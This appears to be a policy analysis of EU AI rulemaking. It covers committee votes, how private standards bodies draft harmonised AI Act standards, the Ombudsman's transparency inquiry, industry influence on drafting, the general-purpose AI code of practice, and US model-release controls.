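When a committee gives no opinion and the Commission acts alone, governments and the Commission can each blame the other. In decisions on crops and weedkillers, they can also point to a scientific agency. The Commission can say that the agency found no reason to refuse, and the agency can say that it only assessed the risk and approved nothing. Both statements are true, and they make it even harder for voters to know whom to hold responsible.

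Abstaining is especially useful to a divided government. The German coalition that took office in 2021 had promised to take glyphosate off the market by the end of 2023. Its parties then disagreed about how to vote on the renewal, so Germany abstained. The renewal went through without any of them having voted for it. In 2017, people could hold one minister accountable because they knew his vote had decided the renewal, and he had to defend himself for weeks.

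The Commission dislikes this arrangement too. Its president Jean-Claude Juncker complained in 2016 that it had to decide on glyphosate whenever governments could not, and the next year it proposed a reform that would have made each country's vote public. *Rethinking the constitutional architecture of EU executive rulemaking* attributes that proposal more to the Commission's wish to shift the blame than to an interest in openness. That may be right, but publishing votes would still help the public. The Commission also gains from the present system, since it gets the final say in cases where a confident majority of governments might have rewritten its draft.

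Governments have defensible reasons to abstain. A minister may think a product is safe and still believe that the law ignores what worries people. But abstention looks the same whether it comes from honest doubt, a coalition quarrel or a wish to avoid angering farmers, and a government that doesn't have to publish its vote doesn't have to disclose its reason.

### Which findings apply to AI?

AI committees are too new to have been studied much, and the larger counts of committee votes end in 2018, but some of the findings should still hold because they follow from the voting rules. The AI Act's committee uses the examination procedure, under which committees approved nearly everything, with some dissent in about one vote in five. Its positive opinions on the scientific panel and on the Commission's investigations fit that pattern. These measures mostly set procedure and probably cause little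 controversy, unlike a specification on bias in hiring software or a vote on hands-off driving in towns.

The power to vote also seems to give governments more influence during consultation. National officials who sit both on voting committees and on expert groups without a vote have told researchers that the Commission makes more effort to accommodate governments where they can vote. The July 2026 amendments replaced the committee's votes on codes of practice with an opinion from a board of the same governments. If the pattern holds, those governments will have less influence on the codes even though the Commission still consults them.

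The hopeful findings from the foodstuffs committee transfer less easily to AI. Its members could draw on a standing scientific committee and on international bodies that had studied additives for decades, so a weak claim about health had a fair chance of being exposed. Officials judging an AI system have much less shared evidence, because experts have not agreed on how to measure many of the risks and the systems change with each software update. Good arguments may still prevail, but officials who lack that evidence are likely to rely on the company's figures or on their government's general attitude to technology.

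Those figures also come from fewer companies. When the Commission set the carbon benchmarks, it could compare many producers within an industry, and each had some reason to challenge a rival's exaggerations. In the Tesla case, one manufacturer did most of the driving that produced the data, although RDW also ran its own tests. A handful of companies build the most advanced general-purpose models, and outsiders often cannot examine how those models work. Stigler's theory would predict strong lobbying here.

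According to the control account, governments defend their own industries, but most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. Few European governments have a domestic AI business to protect, though France has Mistral and Germany has Tesla's car factory near Berlin. Officials from the other countries may therefore be freer to be strict than their colleagues were on chemicals or food. They may also be less well informed, because no company at home is explaining the technology to them.

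The deadlock over genetically modified crops could recur in vehicle approvals, where the Commission must eventually answer a company's application and governments may disagree about something the legal test leaves out. It is less likely to recur in the same form under the AI Act, because nobody applies for a common specification and the Commission can choose not to write one. If the Commission expected governments to split over how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may reject, it could avoid an embarrassing vote by never proposing a limit. The choice would then stay with the private standards bodies or the companies themselves.

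## How do private standards bodies come to write rules for the AI Act?

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. It used a method dating from 1985, in which EU product laws set "essential requirements" and private bodies write the technical detail. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, wrote in September 2025 that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" for AI as well as technical ones. Her letter to the Commission, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, opened an inquiry that lasted until November 2026.

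### One standard's route to the Official Journal

In late 2025 the quality management standard, prEN 18286, was further along than the other main standards for the Act. It supports Article 17, which requires companies that sell high-risk systems to have written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring them. A maker of hiring software, for instance, would need procedures for checking its training data and reporting serious incidents.

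The process starts when the Commission drafts a request that lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. National officials then vote on the request in the Committee on Standards, another comitology committee. The European Commission's *Draft Summary Record of the 22nd meeting of the CoS* (2021) shows that this vote can take place in writing. CEN and CENELEC may refuse a request, but they accepted the one for the AI Act. The Commission based the 2023 version on its proposal for the Act and replaced it in 2025 with one that matched the final law.

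Private experts then write the text in JTC 21's five working groups. The group on operational matters drafted the quality-management standard and unanimously agreed on its text on 14 October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation, takes part in JTC 21 and provides the newsletter's secretariat.

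The draft next went to public enquiry, which stayed open until 22 January 2026. Each national standards body collects comments from anyone in its country and votes on the draft. A Polish trade union would therefore send its comments to the Polish standards body. The JTC 21 secretariat has asked the national bodies to pass on comments that reflect a national consensus, so the Polish body may not forward an objection that Polish companies dispute. Under the normal procedure, the working group then revises the draft in response to the comments, and the national bodies approve or reject the result in a second ballot, the Formal Vote.

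Finally, the Commission checks the finished standard against the Act and its own request and, if satisfied, cites it in the Official Journal. National officials do not vote on the citation, and Parliament has no veto over it. The Journal prints only the standard's title and number, and readers have normally had to buy the text from a national standards body.

### Why a voluntary standard can bind

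Once a standard is cited, following it creates a presumption of conformity with the law. The presumption covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, and every candidate standard must include an annex matching its clauses to articles of the law. If the annex links the quality-management standard only to Article 17, following that standard creates no presumption that a system meets the requirements on bias or accuracy.

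Suppose a company with twelve employees sells hiring software. If it follows a cited standard on bias, it can show an inspector that it carried out each step, and the inspector has to explain why that was not enough. If it uses its own method, it has to persuade the inspector that the method meets a law whose key word is "appropriate". It will probably need a lawyer, and customers may prefer a rival whose compliance they can check against a list. Anjinho observed in her letter that following a harmonised standard can in practice be the only way to demonstrate compliance.

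For some systems, the AI Act penalises companies more directly for not using harmonised standards. A company that sells high-risk biometric AI, such as software that identifies people in a crowd, may assess its own product if it has fully applied the standards. Otherwise, an outside certification body must examine the system.

Companies can still refuse to follow a standard, and a large one with a good legal department sometimes will, but most will comply. So when the experts in a working group decide how to test for discrimination, they decide it for most employers' software in Europe.

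### Two judgments that changed what a standard is

In October 2016 the Court of Justice ruled that it can interpret a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal, because such a standard is part of EU law. The case began when James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed rock from Irish Asphalt. The rock contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell, and the floors cracked. Whether the rock met the contract depended on an Irish version of a European standard, so the Irish courts asked the Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret that standard.

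The Court based that answer on the Commission's role. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission requests it, must subject the work to "detailed monitoring", and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. The judgment therefore gave standards a higher status and made the Commission answerable for them. The Commission later moved its citations from the journal's notices section to its legislation section.

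Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for access to four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of CEN, which holds the copyright. On 5 March 2024 the Court ruled against the Commission. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, because the rule of law requires free access to the law, including these standards.

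Under the two judgments, once the Commission cites an AI standard, anyone can demand to read it, and a national court can ask the Court of Justice what one of its clauses means. The judgments gave the public no rights over how experts write the standard. Anjinho pointed out in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court did not decide whether people may also see the agendas, minutes and lists of participants behind a standard.

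### What outsiders can see of the drafting

Very little of that material is public. The internal rules of CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the bodies that take part. At the start of each meeting, the chair presents a code of conduct that forbids participants to reveal a speaker's identity or employer without consent. The code applies to anything not in the official minutes. It is meant to encourage candour, as are the confidentiality rules for committees of national officials.

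JTC 21 keeps its papers on an online platform that requires a login. The platform shows which national standards body nominated each expert, but not the expert's employer. The register of EU committees lists the ministries and agencies that attend meetings of national officials, such as those on Tesla's software, so outsiders know more about who took part in those meetings than about who wrote the AI standards.

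In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels non-profit that studies corporate lobbying, asked the Commission for the agendas and minutes of the working group on operational matters and for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts. The Commission's digital department answered that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. But the Commission later told the Ombudsman that five officials in one of its units have logins to the JTC 21 folders. EU access rules cover documents that an institution holds. On the Commission's reading, the public has no right to see papers that Commission officials consult on somebody else's server.

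CEN and CENELEC reply that they have done more to inform the public about AI standards than about any ordinary standard. JTC 21 has a website and a LinkedIn group, and the inclusiveness newsletter, with about 500 subscribers, reports the status of every draft. It shows, for example, that the bias standard is late, but not what is in it or who opposed which clause.

Technical work does not need this much secrecy. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's basic standards, publishes its drafts and mailing-list discussions. But it gives its standards away, while the national bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC sell theirs and so have a financial reason to keep late drafts off the internet. That reason does not apply to a list of experts' employers.

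### What the Commission checks

Seven European Commission officials are registered as observers in JTC 21. They attend meetings and explain what the Act requires, but they have no vote and do not draft text. Five work in the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. The Commission argues that their presence catches problems early. When it relied on outside consultants, it says, it often discovered only at the end that it could not cite a standard.

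In February 2025, two months before the draft standards for the Act were due, about a dozen officials reviewed all of them. They found that the technical requirements were written at the wrong level of detail, and that there were problems with how the standards fitted together and what each one covered.

The best evidence that the Commission's checks can block a standard is its rejection of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Adopting it for Article 17 would have saved JTC 21 a good deal of work, but the Commission found it unsuitable because its aims and its understanding of risk differ from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own goals, whereas the AI Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A hiring tool that wrongly rejects qualified women may pose a serious risk to them but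 a small one to its maker, if few of them ever find out. Adopting ISO's definition would have changed whose losses count while appearing to change only terminology.

For the final assessment, officials will use a checklist that CEN, CENELEC and the Commission agreed on for harmonised standards in general, and it fits AI awkwardly. One criterion requires a standard to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and another requires it to avoid interpreting the law. A standard that sets a figure for the Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" interprets the law, but one that lets each company set its own figure leaves room for choice. A further criterion requires a standard to cover the product and not the company's competence or resources, though a quality-management standard is almost entirely about the company.

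The Commission told the Ombudsman that standard-setting is a private activity, and that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard follows the procedure and meets the law's requirements. This division works for braking distances. But if two drafts both satisfied the Act and one allowed twice as many wrongful rejections as the other, the Commission would, on this view, have to accept whichever JTC 21 preferred.

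The Commission may also find it hard to reject a standard. Many of the officials who will judge the drafts have spent years helping the experts improve them, so they know the texts better than any consultant could, but they also share some responsibility for them. A rejection would leave companies without a standard for many more months, and the Commission has been pressing CEN and CENELEC to hurry.

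Parliament or a member state can formally object that a cited standard does not fully meet the law's requirements, and the Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. The procedure can be slow. In 2021 the Commission told the Committee on Standards that 15 objections were open, apparently including some from before 2013. The Commission also decides objections to standards it approved itself. Withdrawal is still a serious sanction, because a company that relied on the standard loses its presumption of conformity.

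### Dropping a vote to save time

JTC 21 missed its first deadline, April 2025. The Commission's new request moved the deadline to August 2026, the month the Act's high-risk rules were then due to start, so companies would have had no time to apply the standards. In September 2025 the JTC 21 secretariat projected that the first standards would arrive in the second half of 2026. Its slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), attribute the delay to the novelty of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the arrival of many experts who had never drafted a standard, so some of the delay came from letting more people in.

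On 30 September that year, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC stopped registering new AI projects unrelated to the Commission's request. In mid-October the boards adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* calls an exceptional package. A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and the working groups would then receive them for information and final comments. CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without a Formal Vote if the national bodies approved it at the public enquiry.

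The drafts were then at very different stages:

| Subject of the standard | State in November 2025, according to ETUC |
|---|---|
| Quality management | In public enquiry |
| Cybersecurity | With the Commission for a preview before public enquiry |
| Risk management | Working group still settling requests to reconsider parts of the text |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Scope approved, drafting under way |
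| Accuracy and robustness | Scope approved, drafting under way |
| Quality of data sets | First working draft tentatively expected in December 2025 |
| Managing bias | First working draft tentatively expected in December 2025 |

The standards on data and bias, which raise the hardest questions of value, were among the least advanced. They were probably among the six that the small group was to finish, though CEN and CENELEC's announcement does not list them. If so, the measure moved the most disputed texts from open working groups to a few people, chosen from those who could already afford to attend often.

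Some experts in the working groups raised concerns about the boards' decisions, and the committee's chair wrote an implementation plan meant to take those concerns into account. Under the normal procedure, comments from the enquiry shape the text that the national bodies finally approve. The exceptional procedure drops the Formal Vote, and JTC 21 deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts to prepare straight after publication. A patients' group could make a point that persuades every expert involved, and the first edition, which companies will build their systems around, would still come out unchanged. To change it, the group would have to persuade national standards bodies to vote against the whole draft.

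CEN and CENELEC can fairly defend skipping the second ballot. The enquiry stays open to everyone, the measure is temporary, and the boards consulted the consumer, environmental, union and small-business organisations that the EU funds to take part in standard-setting. A late standard would also hurt firms, chiefly small ones that would have to work out compliance by themselves. But the case for haste weakened when Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. With sixteen months or more available, JTC 21 had time to revise its drafts and hold the second ballot.

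In February 2026 all the harmonised standards for the Act were still in development, and the Commission had cited none. CEN and CENELEC had promised the key standards by the fourth quarter of 2026, which ends in a few weeks. Once they are delivered, the Commission will still have to assess and cite them. It has considered issuing guidance until then, and in February it had no plans to write common specifications itself.

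### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) sent the European Commission questions in December 2024, while it was finishing a report on AI standards. The Commission replied in January 2025 in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025). It called transparency a key principle of standard-setting, but wrote that it could not share the minutes with the general public because of data protection and copyright. It also wrote that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. In May CEO sent the Commission a legal paper arguing that the rule of law applies to the drafting of standards as well as to the result.

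On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) complained to the European Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants declare their interests and name their clients, open the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. CEO's model was the Commission's expert groups. The Ombudsman had concluded in an earlier inquiry that those groups' agendas, minutes and participants' contributions should appear in a public register.

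Anjinho opened her inquiry on 26 September with 13 questions and a demand to inspect documents, including a list of JTC 21's members and their affiliations. She found the Commission's denial of responsibility hard to reconcile with the Court's case law. Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen replied for the Commission on 12 February 2026. The Commission accepted that it had to monitor the process in detail and verify the final drafts, but objected that CEO had left out the part of its earlier answer that mentioned its power to refuse a standard.

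The European Commission conceded little on transparency. It mainly argued that a standard has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts, minutes or agendas. It concluded that it had to refuse to disclose them because disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. Its reading of the judgment is reasonable, but the result is that the public gains the right to read a standard only when the public can no longer change the text. The enquiry partly addresses this by showing a nearly finished draft, but it doesn't reveal which options the experts rejected.

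The Commission also opposed applying the expert-group rules to JTC 21, because experts under those rules must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that make AI, along with their knowledge. That is a good reason not to demand neutrality from engineers whom an industry sends to represent it, but a poor reason not to identify them. The expert-group rules require independence only from people appointed in a personal capacity, and let companies and associations join openly as representatives of an interest.

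In April 2026 Anjinho thanked the Commission for clarifying how it monitors JTC 21 and involves outsiders. She considered the question of transparency still open, and asked for a meeting before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more transparency from the standards bodies.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold standards bodies accountable, subjected standards to meaningful review before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. But she stressed that transparency matters in every procedure for designing measures that will play a key role in carrying out EU law. She encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make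 the standards bodies more open, and added a series of suggestions. The headline of her office's announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), mentions only the request. The published summary gives the suggestions only in general terms. Her April letter had concentrated on agendas, minutes, and the list of participants.

The Ombudsman's finding concerns whether the Commission administered properly, not whether the standard-setting process is legitimate, and the Commission had done roughly what the law requires of it. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so she has no authority over their rules, which cause most of the secrecy. By February no AI Act standard had reached the final assessment, so her favourable view of the Commission's review also has to rest on preparatory work, namely the 2025 stocktake and the rejection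 of the ISO standard.

Her suggestions do not bind the Commission, but it has some means to act on them. It already attaches conditions to its requests, and the one for AI requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how well they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission could ask for published minutes and affiliations in the same way. CEN and CENELEC could refuse such a request, but they would lose a task that gives their documents the force of law.

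### A new law on standards

On 6 October 2026, the Commission also proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four. The proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may use common specifications, and let other standards organisations contribute. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a Brussels group that promotes open technology. In SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), three organisations that represent small firms support the aims but call for a stronger voice for small business.

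The proposal would let companies use interim outputs, texts that a standards body has not yet finished, to support their claim to conform. This would weaken the Commission's argument to the Ombudsman, because the Commission refused to open JTC 21's drafts on the ground that unfinished texts have no legal effect. If some unfinished texts gain legal effect, the Court's reasoning about toy standards should apply to them too, and the public could ask to read them while they can still change. Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the proposal, and could add the right to request these texts.

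## How much access does industry have, and does access change the rules?

Campaigners argue that small firms, consumers and unions need a stronger voice in AI standards because large companies dominate the drafting. Two counts of JTC 21's members differ on whether large companies do dominate. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* identified 143 members and found that 78 (55%) came from companies or consultancies. A year later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee. The Commission relied on a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025.

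### Two counts of one committee

The Observatory's researchers searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added others described as members in posts or conference profiles. They counted 54 people from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. The report does not place the other 29 in any of these groups, though some presumably work for public authorities or national standards bodies.

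The list was incomplete. The Commission said at the time that the committee had more than 200 experts, and CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* gives a figure of over 300 from more than 20 countries. If there were exactly 200, the business share could have been anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on who the 57 people missing from the list were. There may be a bias in who announces membership online, although the Observatory saw no reason to expect one. A consultant who sells advice on AI standards can win customers by advertising a seat on the committee, while a civil servant gains little.

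The missing names matter less for the counts of individual companies, which a longer list could only raise. The Observatory found four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, and two from Amazon. It could not confirm every membership, but several insiders thought the list looked accurate. More than half of the 54 corporate members came from European companies. American companies supplied nearly a quarter, or about 13 people, which is as many as civil society sent.

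The questionnaire could in principle reach every expert, but the Commission did not tell the Ombudsman how many replied or how large each group was. The results are on a platform that requires a login. If 100 of 250 experts replied, and 55 of those 100 worked outside industry, the Commission's statement would be true of those who replied, but companies could still employ most of the other 150.

People who feel shut out also have more reason to answer questions about inclusiveness. The High-Level Forum on European Standardisation (HLF), which advises the Commission, reviewed how well national standards bodies include small firms and civil society. HLF (2024) reports that small firms and their associations sent about 35% of the replies, large companies and their associations 20%, trade unions 11%, consumer associations 10%, other non-profits 8.5% and academics 5%. These shares don't measure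 how many seats each group holds in the national standards bodies.

The largest difference between the two counts may be how they classified consultants. The Observatory counted them as business, but a self-employed consultant filling in the questionnaire could reasonably have called herself independent. Reclassifying the 24 consultants as independent would cut the Observatory's business share from 55% of members to 38%. Both claims of a majority could therefore be true of the same 143 people.

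Consultants should be counted with whoever pays for their work. A consultant hired by a software company to attend meetings represents industry, but one who attends at her own expense to build a reputation may not. Consultants on JTC 21 do not have to declare publicly whom they represent, so questionnaires and LinkedIn searches cannot classify them reliably.

Two months before the questionnaire, the Commission gave the Observatory a different answer in writing. It acknowledged that industry still supplied most participants and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical standards. It added that fundamental-rights groups were taking part far more than in standards for other product-safety laws (European Commission, 2025). The committee is unlikely to have changed much in two months, so the difference probably comes from how participants were categorized. Overall, the evidence suggests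 that companies and consultants supply roughly half of the experts, perhaps somewhat more.

### Where the votes are

Experts in a working group speak as individuals, but national delegations vote on the drafts. Each national standards body has its own AI committee, which settles the delegation's position by consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained information on three of these committees for *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), which reports that people representing corporate interests made up 56% of the French committee, 50% of the British and 58% of the Dutch.

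Civil society had very few seats on the national committees: 4% of the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. The Dutch committee included more branches of the electronics company Philips than civil society organisations. These figures are better evidence than the count of JTC 21 because they come from the national bodies' own information, but they cover only three countries. The British body takes part in European standard-setting although the UK has left the EU.

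A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and easily afford the fees. One expert told the Observatory about hearing people from seven countries make very similar points, then learning that they all had "the same line manager". Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, also described experts from one company supporting each other under different flags. Participants hear only a speaker's name and country, so they can mistake one company's view for agreement among countries. These accounts come from a few people, and nobody has published figures on how often this happens.

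Microsoft employees regularly head the German, British and Irish delegations. The rules require a head of delegation to present the position that the national committee agreed on, but a head can still ask a question at a useful moment or support a proposal so half-heartedly that others object. Microsoft hosted the committee's plenary meeting at its Dublin office in February 2024, and Amazon sponsored the one in Turin that November. Hosting a meeting brings goodwill and informal conversations, but it is weak evidence that any clause changed as a result.

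Membership lists are also a poor guide to who does the work. An officer of one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the subject and at most five write the standards. If so, a company with one full-time standards employee may have more influence than ten members who read the drafts once a month.

### What it costs to take part

For *A peek into European standards making for AI*, Gornet and Herman (2024) attended JTC 21 meetings and interviewed 16 of its experts. The experts had very different experiences depending on whom they worked for, but agreed that the system was hard to understand and that too few people were available to work on AI standards. Gornet (2025), in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, reports that experts from large companies tend to work in teams, while academics and people from civil society often feel frustrated because they lack time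 and money.

Sending a team matters because five working groups meet in parallel, and one person cannot attend them all. JTC 21 has itself acknowledged the heavy workload, issuing a health and safety paper in March 2025 on managing the stress it causes, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). One non-profit expert told the Observatory that it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

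Money is a further obstacle, because experts normally pay for their own travel and hotels. *Generative AI and international standardization* describes civil society experts who fit the work around other duties and scramble to cover travel costs, while full-time standards experts know the procedures and can more easily advance their employers' aims. International meetings are even harder to attend. When the international committee on AI standards met in Sydney in October 2025, none of the people who write the inclusiveness newsletter could go, so ETUC relied on the meeting's documents to report on it.

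The EU pays four organisations to take part in standard-setting on behalf of groups that would otherwise be absent. On average, the European Commission gives €1.65 million a year to SBS for small firms, €1.37 million to ANEC for consumers, €833,000 to ECOS for the environment and €366,000 to ETUC for workers. The total of about €4.2 million has to cover standards of every kind, from toys to building materials. The Commission's 2025 evaluation found that EU funding mostly offsets these organisations' costs. But that finding counts only the costs they incurred, so it would not show whether an organisation went without a second AI expert because it could not afford one.

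Most of these organisations do more than observe. SBS leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and a group's leader has a large say in deciding when it has reached consensus. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness. ANEC has experts in all the working groups and has published a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects people's rights. ECOS seems mainly to monitor the work.

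All four lack a vote, so they need allies in the national committees. Eight of the 14 member states surveyed in HLF's *Annexes survey results* (2024) had no office or contact person to help small firms, societal groups or academics take part in national standard-setting. Four had one for all these groups, and two had one for only some of them.

The Commission's October 2026 proposal on standards aims to increase the representation of smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). This would spread influence more evenly within industry but do less for job applicants or patients, because a small software maker may want light rules as much as a large one does.

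### Does attendance change the text?

In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the best-known research on who prevails in standard-setting, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies about their part in writing international accounting and product standards and how far they got their way. Technical skill and market power were not enough to win. On product standards, European companies generally reported more success than American ones, and Büthe and Mattli attributed this to differences in domestic institutions. Germany's standards body, DIN, for example, learns of international proposals early, tells its members and presents a single agreed position. The United States has many competing standards bodies, so its companies often learned of proposals late and did not present a common position.

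Büthe and Mattli's surveys recorded what managers thought of their own influence, which managers may overrate. Still, if the explanation is right, Microsoft's place at the head of three delegations in JTC 21 would remove the handicap they described, because an American company with offices in Berlin, Dublin and London can join the well-organised European system from the inside. The surveys could not cover this effect on JTC 21.

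Insiders also told the Observatory that acting early matters. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a draft often starts as an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy can submit it at once, and others then have to argue against an existing text. The company has less to change if the standard stays close to its policy.

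JTC 21 started from international standards on many subjects. According to the committee's own progress list, more than a third of the standards in development had a high or very high similarity to texts by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The list named an editor for seven of those texts, and six of the seven editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. Company staff had therefore shaped some of the European drafts before European experts saw them. This gave them real influence, but an editor records what a group agrees and cannot simply write what an employer wants.

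The clearest attempt to shape a European text this way concerned ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that the Commission later found unsuitable. An expert who worked on both the international and European committees described "a big push" from American technology companies to use it for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international text and was also the European editor on the subject. Other experts objected that the standard dealt with organisations, while the Act regulates products. The two sides agreed to go through it line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from the rest.

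The companies therefore lost on the main point, but the argument delayed the work on quality management by more than a year. Some interviewees suspected that large companies welcomed delay because they preferred to settle matters internationally. The interviewees may be right, but they offered no document to support this, and a company that sells AI in Europe also has a reason to want the standards finished, since without them it has to work out compliance by itself.

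ISO's definition of risk may not be a sign of industry influence, because ISO used it for risk management in general long before the AI Act, and its committees expect new standards to follow it. One expert feared that the definition would let companies weigh risks to people's rights against "opportunity and profit", but companies may have found it convenient without having introduced it.

A researcher would need successive drafts, the comments on each, and a record of who made them to show that a participant changed a European standard. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis for JTC 21, whose working drafts and comments are confidential. Even the comments would only partly show who influenced the text, because the usual form identifies the national body that sent a comment, not the company whose employee wrote it.

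Researchers also have trouble identifying industry's influence because industry's preferences and the committee's caution can produce the same text. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, told the Observatory that many participants prefer standards that describe best practice to ones with enforceable requirements. Standards bodies already tend to avoid hard normative choices, and Gornet found that the Act's emphasis on ethics and rights confuses technical experts. A vague standard on bias could therefore result from companies lobbying for vagueness, or from engineers feeling they had no right to decide what fairness requires. Most likely both would have contributed, and researchers could not tell how much each had mattered from the published standard alone.

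### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose AI models took another route, through a voluntary code of practice. The AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office invite model makers and national authorities to help draft the code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". Parliament and the Council gave the regulated companies a stronger role in the process than their critics.

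Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, led the drafting. The chairs were responsible for the text, so the Observatory overstated the companies' role when it concluded, with the code half finished, that model makers would do the bulk of the work. But model makers also met the chairs and vice-chairs in dedicated workshops, a private hearing that no other participants had.

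The chairs, unlike JTC 21, published their drafts, so outsiders could see what changed. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final code in July 2025. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that makers of the most capable models always had to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider. Several MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission. The final code kept four risks on the list that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

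The change suited companies, which had complained that the drafts went beyond the Act, but there is also a legal reason for it. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small hiring tool can discriminate just as a large model can. The chairs might have made the same change without hearing from any company. Outsiders cannot tell whether the companies' complaints or the legal reason mattered more, because the published drafts show what the chairs changed but not what companies told them in the workshops.

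The companies did not get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign the final code, arguing that it went further than the Act and created legal uncertainty. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed. Because signing is voluntary, defenders of the process can argue that a code no developer would sign would have protected nobody. Bengio and his fellow chair Nuria Oliver also stressed that the code would bring mostly non-European companies under some basic rules. Critics reply that a voluntary code gives companies bargaining power that citizens, such as job applicants, lack, because a company can threaten not to sign.

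### An American process with no committee

In the United States, an extreme case, officials and companies settle matters without a committee vote. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

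The public can see little of how the Trump administration's AI testing framework works. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, a report by The Information, described the government's refusal in early November. The EU's committees look fairly open by comparison, with their register of votes and public enquiries.

The American interventions restricted the companies, which seems to be evidence against capture, but without published criteria nobody outside can check whether officials treat competitors alike. A company that knows the officials well might get its model cleared sooner than a rival, or learn informally what the tests contain. Officials might also use their discretion to punish a company they dislike, which would be an abuse of power rather than capture. A published test and a list of decisions would help distinguish these possibilities and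 would also benefit companies.

### What only developers know

Companies can reply, with good reason, that they know things about AI systems that nobody else does. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. A hiring-software maker knows how its system fails on unusual CVs, what a further test would cost, and which proposed measurements its customers could not carry out. A committee without such people could write a standard that nobody can follow, and small firms would suffer most because they could not afford to develop an alternative.

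Companies' expertise justifies hearing them and letting them help with the drafting. It also explains some of the attendance numbers that critics find suspicious. With five working groups, a company that sends four people may be sending one specialist to each of four groups. But experts' knowledge is just as useful when everyone knows who pays them, so it doesn't justify a consultant hiding a client or seven colleagues presenting themselves as representatives of seven countries.

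Companies also have a stake in the facts they supply. If a company reports that halving its false rejections would triple its costs, others on the committee may be unable to check the claim, and the company gains if they believe it. Competitors can sometimes correct an exaggeration, as they could when the EU set carbon benchmarks, but they all tend to prefer a cheaper rule.

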